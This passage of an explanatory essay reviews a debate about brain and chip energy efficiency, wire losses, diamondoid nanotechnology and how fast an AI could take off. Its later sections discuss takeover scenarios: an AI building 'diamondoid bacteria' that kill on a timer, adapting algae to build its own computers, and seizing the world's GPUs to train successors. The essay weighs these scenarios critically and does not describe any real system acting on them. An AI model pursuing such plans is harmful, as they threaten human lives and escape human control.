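where C is the capacitance, V the voltage, L the length and ε₀ a constant of nature, 8.85 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre. For one millimetre this is 0.0012 femtojoules, more than 60,000 times less than Cannell's figure. The thickness of the wire drops out, because only the ratio of the two widths matters.

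Cannell answered that 10 millivolts was unrealistic for such a thin wire, because a reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt, which at that voltage requires about 100 electrons. But the wire in the example meets this requirement, since its 0.0012 femtojoules equal 7.5 electronvolts, spread over roughly 1,500 electrons. Cannell and Byrnes disagreed about whether a signal needs the energy for reliability only once or again at every nanometre, and standard circuit theory supports Byrnes. Byrnes estimated the noise on the wire at about 0.015 millivolts, hundreds of times smaller than the signal.

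Cannell said he would change his mind if anyone found an ordinary wire at room temperature that measurably used less than 2 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Spxtr then worked out the loss in a real product, 100 metres of a rigid coaxial cable called LDF5-50A:

1. One watt of signal enters at 5 gigahertz. The cable's rated loss is 10.9 decibels, so about 81 milliwatts come out and 0.92 watts turn into heat. (Spxtr wrote 94 milliwatts, a slip that hardly changes the result.)
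2. Thermal noise is kT times the bandwidth. At 370 kelvin, near the hottest the cable allows, that is 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ watts.
3. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most information a noisy channel can carry as B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the bandwidth, S the received signal and N the noise. This comes to 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits a second.
4. Dividing the heat by the number of bits and by 100,000 millimetres gives about 0.06 femtojoules, which spxtr rounded to 0.05.

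This is over a thousand times less than the tile model's 81 femtojoules. It is a calculation, not the measurement Cannell had asked for, and it assumes a perfect receiver that gets nearly 32 bits out of each cycle. Still, a receiver that got only a tenth as many bits would use about 0.6 femtojoules, well below his threshold.

Cannell replied with the listed power of commercial cables, which works out to roughly 1 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. One of them uses half a watt to send 40 billion bits a second over 15 metres. Spxtr pointed out that these cables have powered transceivers at each end, so the listed power is only an upper limit on what the wire itself loses. Spxtr later guessed that the wire used most of the power and the electronics very little, which would weaken the objection. Signal Integrity Journal's *How Interconnects Work* suggests the objection was sound. It puts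 the power entering a typical 100-ohm line at 10 milliwatts for a 1-volt signal, so four such lines would take in 40 milliwatts, less than a tenth of the half watt listed.

Ege Erdil thought both sides were overconfident. He found the tile model "unphysical and very strange", but doubted that Cannell's numbers matched measured ones so well by chance. He suspected that some other length of about a nanometre explained the match, and he criticised spxtr for dismissing the model without showing what was wrong with it. He had also proposed testing the model on a long cable, though he expected the attempt to beat Cannell's limit to fail. He appears to have written a later reply calling spxtr's calculation "fairly convincing" unless Cannell could answer it.

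### Why chips match the tile model anyway

Byrnes explained the agreement in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), using ideas he credits to Eli Yablonovitch of the University of California, Berkeley. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, because electrons with enough thermal energy leak over a lower barrier. A wire needs about 0.7 millivolts to send a clear signal. Chips use the same voltage for both because converting it at every transistor would be extremely difficult. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so wires on chips lose roughly half a million times more energy than necessary.

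Byrnes's formula then gives about 11 femtojoules per millimetre at 500 millivolts and 44 at 1 volt, close to both real chips and Cannell's 81. The voltage that transistors need depends on thermal noise, which also sets the energy of Cannell's tiles, so the similar answers from two such different models are not very surprising. Byrnes described several possible ways to lower the voltage, including microscopic voltage converters and mechanical switches. He thought the physics was sound but was "not particularly holding [his] breath" for commercial chips.

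In the comments, Cannell regretted calling his limit "fundamental" and said he had meant a tradeoff between energy, size and speed. Another commenter traced the tile model to papers by Ralph Cavin and Victor Zhirnov and concluded that Cannell had misread them. Cavin and Zhirnov used tiles to estimate the energy of a chip packed as densely as possible, where each switch must copy its output to about four others. For long wires, they used the same capacitance formula as Byrnes.

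| Wire | Femtojoules per bit per millimetre |
|---|---|
| Thinnest axons (Cannell's estimate) | 100 |
| Tile model | 81 |
| Chip wire at 500 millivolts (Byrnes) | 11 |
| Axons with insulation (Cannell's estimate) | 5 |
| Commercial cables, including electronics | 1 to 5 |
| Coaxial cable (spxtr) | 0.06 |
| Coaxial wire at 10 millivolts (Byrnes) | 0.0012 |

The calculations for metal wires do not apply directly to the brain. Ions have to renew an impulse as it travels along an axon, and Cannell reasonably said that his tile model describes this process better than it describes copper wire. He took the similar figures for axons and chips as evidence that evolution and engineers had reached the same practical limit. Byrnes's explanation undermines that argument, because the figure for chips comes from the voltage of their transistors, and axons have no transistors.

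Axons use thousands of times more energy than physics requires to send a bit, which supports Yudkowsky's general view of the brain. But they use too little of the brain's energy to explain his half-million-fold gap. Cannell estimated in one comment that wiring uses about one of the brain's ten watts, and in another that interconnect accounts for about 90 percent of the energy used. Even if the second estimate is right, perfect wires would make the brain only ten times more efficient. The rest of any such gap has to come from synapses.

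*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) allows a more direct test of Cannell's claim about practical computers. It estimates how far the standard chip technology could improve, counting losses from switching, wiring and leakage. Its central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of the time. By Cannell's figures, the brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per joule. If one synaptic operation counts as one four-bit operation, conventional chips could eventually be about 50 to 500 times as efficient as the brain. The comparison is rough, because a synapse also stores and adjusts its weight. It still suggests that Cannell placed the brain too close to the practical limit, and that the gap is far smaller than a factor of half a million.

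### The prize

The organiser, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had promised not to judge who was right. He would reward anyone who engaged seriously with Cannell's technical claims and moved the debate forward, and he ignored arguments about whether AI would cause a catastrophe. When he announced the contest, he was unconvinced by DaemonicSigil's first post, in which he thought DaemonicSigil had retreated to the weaker claim that exotic reversible computers might do better.

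Spxtr called Cannell's model "a crackpot theory" and stopped arguing with him, and Gietelink Oldenziel replied that contestants could win without persuading Cannell. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel honoured DaemonicSigil for the simulations of erasure, spxtr mainly for the cable calculation, Byrnes for his patience and learning, and Erdil for pressing both sides to say exactly where they disagreed. Cannell, Eli Tyre and Gietelink Oldenziel funded the $150 prize for each winner.

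Gietelink Oldenziel, who described himself as a layman, had once given a talk presenting Cannell's view. By the end of the discussion he was "much more skeptical" and had learned how far that view departed from established physics. He thought the tile model was probably invalid, and that Cannell should at least explain it in much more detail and submit it to peer review. Cannell had said earlier that he was working on a better write-up. Gietelink Oldenziel still found many of Cannell's ideas about design tradeoffs sensible, and said they continued to influence how he thought about brains and future computers.

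## Weak chemical bonds, nanotechnology and fast takeoff

More efficient switches and wires could speed up an AI's growth only if the AI could build them quickly. Yudkowsky expected it to do so with nanotechnology, machinery that works at the scale of molecules. He has long argued that such machinery would far outperform living cells, because the proteins that carry out most of a cell's functions keep their shape through weak forces.

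Yudkowsky has made this claim since at least 2008, when his essay "Dark Side Epistemology" listed these weak forces among the signs that nobody designed the human body. In "AGI Ruin" (2022), he imagined an AI building "diamondoid bacteria" that live on sunlight and air, hide in people's blood and kill on a timer. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal found no use of the phrase earlier than a tweet by Yudkowsky in September 2021. In his 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky spoke of "covalently bonded equivalents of biology" that would replace proteins and their "static cling".

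### Strong and weak bonds

In a covalent bond, two atoms share electrons. Van der Waals forces are much weaker attractions that arise when the electrons of neighbouring atoms shift slightly to one side. Hydrogen bonds are stronger than van der Waals forces. They form when a hydrogen atom that has partly lost its electron to one neighbour attracts the spare electrons of another. The table gives typical energies for a mole of bonds (6 × 10²³ bonds) and compares each bond's energy with kT, the scale of the energy of thermal motion, at body temperature.

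| Bond | Kilojoules per mole | Multiples of kT |
|---|---|---|
| Covalent (between two carbon atoms) | about 350 | about 135 |
| Ionic (between opposite charges) | 170 to 1,500 | 66 to 580 |
| Hydrogen | about 10 | about 4 |
| Van der Waals | 0.4 to 4 | 0.2 to 1.6 |

Body heat therefore breaks single weak bonds all the time and almost never breaks a covalent one.

A protein contains both covalent bonds and weaker ones. The cell joins amino acids into a chain with covalent bonds, and the chain then folds. Hydrogen bonds hold its backbone in coils and sheets. Several forces determine the final shape, including the tendency of oily parts to cluster away from water and, in some proteins, additional covalent bonds between sulfur atoms.

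titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, attacked Yudkowsky's wording in a follow-up, *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*. Biology is already full of covalent bonds, so the phrase "covalently bonded equivalents" makes no sense if taken literally. Yudkowsky replied that a material is only as strong as its weakest link. Steel beams that someone has joined with Scotch tape have the strength of the tape, and flesh likewise tears where its molecules cling to each other. A protein engineer commented that this was how he had understood the claim all along, and that he roughly agreed with it.

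Yudkowsky's reply holds for soft flesh, but many weak bonds together can be strong. By the energies above, about 35 hydrogen bonds are as strong as one covalent bond. An organic chemist told titotal that a long enough strand of collagen, the protein in tendons, will snap before anyone can pull it out of the surrounding material. Yudkowsky also conceded that bone did not fit his account well. Its ionic bonds are as strong as the bonds in diamond, and he thought bone was weaker than diamond mainly because its crystals are irregular and full of fault lines.

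Commenters distinguished strength from toughness, which measures how much energy a material absorbs before it breaks. One gave ordinary diamond a toughness of 2 and bone 2 to 4, rising to as much as 20 where small cracks deflect a larger one. Engineered diamond can reach 26.6. Yudkowsky wrote that he "hadn't expected" a diamond rod to break before a bone one under a sudden blow, and said it would affect his choice of metaphors. A physicist in the same thread estimated that the best possible carbon composite would beat bone, tooth or spider silk by less than a factor of ten. That advantage is far smaller than the ratio of bond energies suggests.

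### What weak bonds are good for

An enzyme must hold two molecules, bring them together and release the product. Weak bonds let it do this and change shape as it works. When a protein wears out, the cell can cut it into amino acids and reuse them, but nothing in a cell could take apart a broken piece of diamond so easily.

Yudkowsky gives a different reason why life relies on weak bonds. Evolution can only make small changes that each help immediately. He argues that a small mutation in a weakly folded protein often yields another working protein, while strongly bonded designs would need several changes at the same time. He compares such designs to the wheel, which is useless without a bearing and has evolved only about three times. This explains why evolution might have missed a better design, but it does not show that one exists or that anyone could build it soon.

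The best-known attempt to build with diamond went badly. A group led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle planned to place carbon atoms one pair at a time, and expected working nanofactories by 2030. At this scale, a tool can hold the atoms only by bonding to them. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one and then tearing it away. In the group's simulations, pulling the tool back from the diamond took about 5 electronvolts, and the carbon tended to come away with it. A germanium-tipped tool failed four times out of five and a silicon-tipped one failed every time, though a later paper reported that the germanium tool always worked.

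The only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few poor images of its surface. It then switched to silicon and had more success. Moriarty told titotal that "Marauding swarms of nanobots won't be with us anytime soon." *Grey goo is unlikely* similarly argues that controlling single atoms during a reaction requires "something very much like an enzyme", which would bring the engineer back to biology.

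titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the pace of research in 2023. Yudkowsky's own forecasts have been far too early. In 1999 he expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010. But human progress is a poor guide to what much better researchers could do, as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out. He asked what a million superintelligences could manage in a few years, and put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory at about 50 percent, though only 5 percent for one made of diamond. titotal answered that experiments would hold them up, since samples and laboratory equipment take time to prepare however clever the designer is. Both men admitted that they were guessing.

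After titotal's first article, Yudkowsky said he had mostly switched to the phrase "covalently bonded" bacteria because the word "diamondoid" distracted people. He also said he would not simply use a pandemic as his example because an AI that killed everyone would lose the people who keep its computers running, so it would first need its own factories. He imagines it adapting algae, which already copy themselves using sunlight, to build the computers it needs.

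### Whether nanomachines could use less energy than cells

Cannell objected to nanotechnology on different grounds. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he argued that cells copy DNA and rearrange matter using close to the least possible energy, so no superintelligence could build nanomachines that use much less. In his second post, he called nanotechnology "mostly a pipe dream" and expected any workable version to look much like biology. He argued that an AI that built computers this way would get something like a million brains in vats, which would take years to learn anything.

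Cannell gave no figure for DNA, but a cell uses roughly the equivalent of two ATP molecules, or about 40 kT, to add each letter. That is enough to erase nearly 60 bits at the Landauer limit, while a letter of DNA carries two. The extra energy helps make copying fast and keeps it from running backward, so Cannell may be right that a practical machine could hardly do better, even though physics allows copying with less energy. His other example was photosynthesis. An experiment with the alga *Chlorella* reached 46.8 percent efficiency, and the best research solar cells reach 47.6 percent, though he thought neither was practical. Turning light into fuel is also a very different task from computing.

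Cannell's claim about energy and Yudkowsky's claim about strength could both be true. A machine made of diamond might cut through a cell membrane and survive temperatures that ruin proteins, yet use as much energy per task as a cell. Weak bonds may even help save energy, because a part held in place by only a few kT takes little energy to move. The commenter Vaniver made a similar point about flight, saying that a bird may use fewer calories per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries passengers. Cannell said that human technology beats biology mainly by packing more energy into a given space, as engines and fast processors do.

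The two men do contradict each other on energy efficiency. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that organisms are "nowhere near the theoretical limits of energy efficiency". Cannell had attacked that view two years earlier, and the weakness of chemical bonds does not support it.

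### More power, more chips and better cooling

Oliver Habryka thought the argument about energy missed the point, because a superintelligence could "just make a brain the size of a factory". He claimed that 10 to 30 orders of magnitude of improvement were available without making computers denser. The upper figure is far too high, since 10³⁰ brains would need the output of tens of thousands of Suns. But Cannell agreed that a one-gigawatt power plant could run 100 million machines as efficient as a brain.

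Cannell answered that such machines did not exist. A gigawatt could power about a million GPUs of the kind available in 2023, or 100,000 human equivalents by his estimate of ten GPUs and 10 kilowatts per human equivalent. He put the cost at over $100 billion and doubted that the result could easily overpower humanity. He estimated that Nvidia, the main supplier, made fewer than 100,000 suitable GPUs a year, but raised this to a few hundred thousand in his second post.

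The 10 kilowatts Cannell allowed for an AI is far more than the 10 or 20 watts a brain uses, but a brain also needs a body and an economy, which use energy too. One commenter noted that American brains together use 6.6 gigawatts, while growing and delivering the country's food takes about 500 and the country as a whole uses 3,300. The national total is 10 kilowatts per person, the same as Cannell's figure. A company deciding whether to replace a worker would care about the price of the electricity, and Cannell's comparison with a brain alone is little help in judging that.

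Another commenter partly supported Cannell, arguing that if a human-level AI takes 10²⁸ operations to train, one 10,000 times larger would take about 10³⁶, because a larger model also needs more data. That is more computing than people have ever done. Smaller AIs would probably have replaced most human workers long before anyone trained a single factory-sized mind. But running many copies of a smaller model avoids this problem, because the model only has to be trained once.

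Steven Byrnes suggested a more modest increase. He argued that a brain-like AI three times larger than any human brain could hold much more complicated thoughts at once, and might make discoveries that no number of ordinary minds would. Scaling up a chimpanzee's brain had produced language, so he saw no reason for the benefits to stop at human size. Cannell replied that language was a one-time change, which let each generation learn from all earlier ones. He expected a larger brain to gain skills and knowledge but not to make a comparable leap, and thought computing power was better used to run a smaller model faster.

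John Wentworth objected to Cannell's treatment of heat. *Brain Efficiency* calculates that a brain running at a billion cycles a second would use about 10 megawatts and become hotter than the surface of the Sun. The formula assumes that heat escapes only as radiation, but brains and chips pass their heat to blood, air or metal. Wentworth proposed

C₁T/R = C₂(T − T₀)/R

where R is the machine's radius, T its temperature, T₀ the coolant's temperature, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The left side is the heat produced per unit of surface, if most of it comes from wires that shorten as the machine shrinks. The right side is the heat that conduction can carry away. R cancels, so a smaller machine would run no hotter, and colder coolant would let it run colder.

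Cannell said he had used the radiation formula only to show how hot an uncooled computer would get. He also pointed out that a synapse uses the same energy however small the brain is. By his lower estimate, wiring accounts for only a tenth of the brain's power. If so, most of the heat would not shrink with the brain, and the cancellation would fail. Wentworth himself was unsure of that step. But Wentworth's broader complaint was fair, because a superintelligence would obviously build a cooling system, and a limit on uncooled machines would not restrain it.

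Cooling does not solve the energy problem either. At a tenth of room temperature, erasing a bit takes a tenth of the energy, but pumping the heat back out uses the nine-tenths saved. Wentworth agreed that the total energy use is roughly the same. Good cooling does let a designer fit more computing into a small space, but this matters much less for a data centre than for a brain that has to fit in a skull.

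Under this pressure, Cannell conceded that energy is "not by itself an especially taut constraint for early AGI", meaning the first AI with general human-level ability. He still thought it would tightly limit a superintelligence. He also agreed that AIs would become much smarter than people, mostly by running faster and using more power. He said that his estimate of the risk, 5 to 10 percent, was lower than Yudkowsky's but did not obviously lead to very different policies. He himself worried that people would gradually lose out to AI economically.

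### How fast hardware could grow

Cannell's best argument against a takeoff within days is about the supply of chips. In his second post, he supposed that an AI seized all the world's high-end GPUs, which he put at under a million. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they could perform about 10²⁶ a day. He estimated that a human-level AI would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations to train, and assumed that each further step would take ten times as many.

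At the high estimate, the first step beyond human level would take about twelve days. At the low estimate, Cannell thought the AI might climb three steps in a week, although by his own figures the first two would take little more than a day and the third nearly twelve more days. He considered even this unlikely, because few chips are available to rent and training across many distant sites is inefficient. He listed better methods for distributed training and a larger rental market among the developments that would make a fast takeoff more likely.

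These limits depend on the number of chips in the world, which grows every year. Habryka offered to bet $1,000 at even odds that the computing power a dollar buys would double at least every three years for the next six years. Cannell was open to the bet if they could agree on which chips and prices to count, but they never made it. Cannell later said he probably should have taken it, at least for the leading chip. Nvidia's H100 had replaced the A100, but its price had risen as much as its performance, so a dollar bought almost no more computing power.

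The bet would have run until 2029, and one chip's price is little evidence about a six-year trend. Cannell also stressed that he had predicted the number of transistors on a chip, not its price. In the same discussion he estimated that transistors could become ten to a hundred times denser, but that the energy to switch one could fall only from about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules to 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. He thought chips could already do very low-precision arithmetic for about 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation, a tenth or less of his estimate for a synapse, though moving the data would use much more energy.

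### How much room software has left

Habryka pointed out that an AI can't improve the thermodynamics of its chips by rewriting its own code. Any gains in the first days would have to come from better algorithms, and the Landauer limit has almost no bearing on those. Cannell eventually agreed that the main question about a fast takeoff was "the amount of slack in software and scaling laws", provided that nanotechnology offered no easy way to build vastly more efficient computers.

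He believed there was little room for improvement, since evolution and AI engineers had settled on the same basic method, and he thought large neural networks were "probably about as good as it gets". He compared AI to video games, where programmers quickly learned to use nearly the full capacity of each new generation of hardware, and nobody could make a modern game run on a 1970s Atari. But in a footnote he said he had found possible improvements of "a few" orders of magnitude, and thought powerful AI would need much of that just to get started.

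A reader asked why software could not produce a gain like the one that separates Einstein from an average person, since their brains use similar amounts of computing. Cannell thought fame exaggerates such differences. He said that about 100 billion people have ever lived and none was ten times as able as John von Neumann, so human ability seems to level off. But this shows at most how capable one kind of brain can be. Another reader expected AI researchers to improve their successors' software by a factor of about 100 over 6 to 12 months, a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky's but still very fast.

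Software has since improved much more than Cannell's argument would suggest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, efficiency rises by a factor of roughly 600 between April 2023 and December 2026, and a millionfold gain would take nearly eight years. Cannell was right to expect steady progress, and a sixfold gain per year is far slower than a takeoff in days, but it largely refutes the idea that existing methods were already close to the best.
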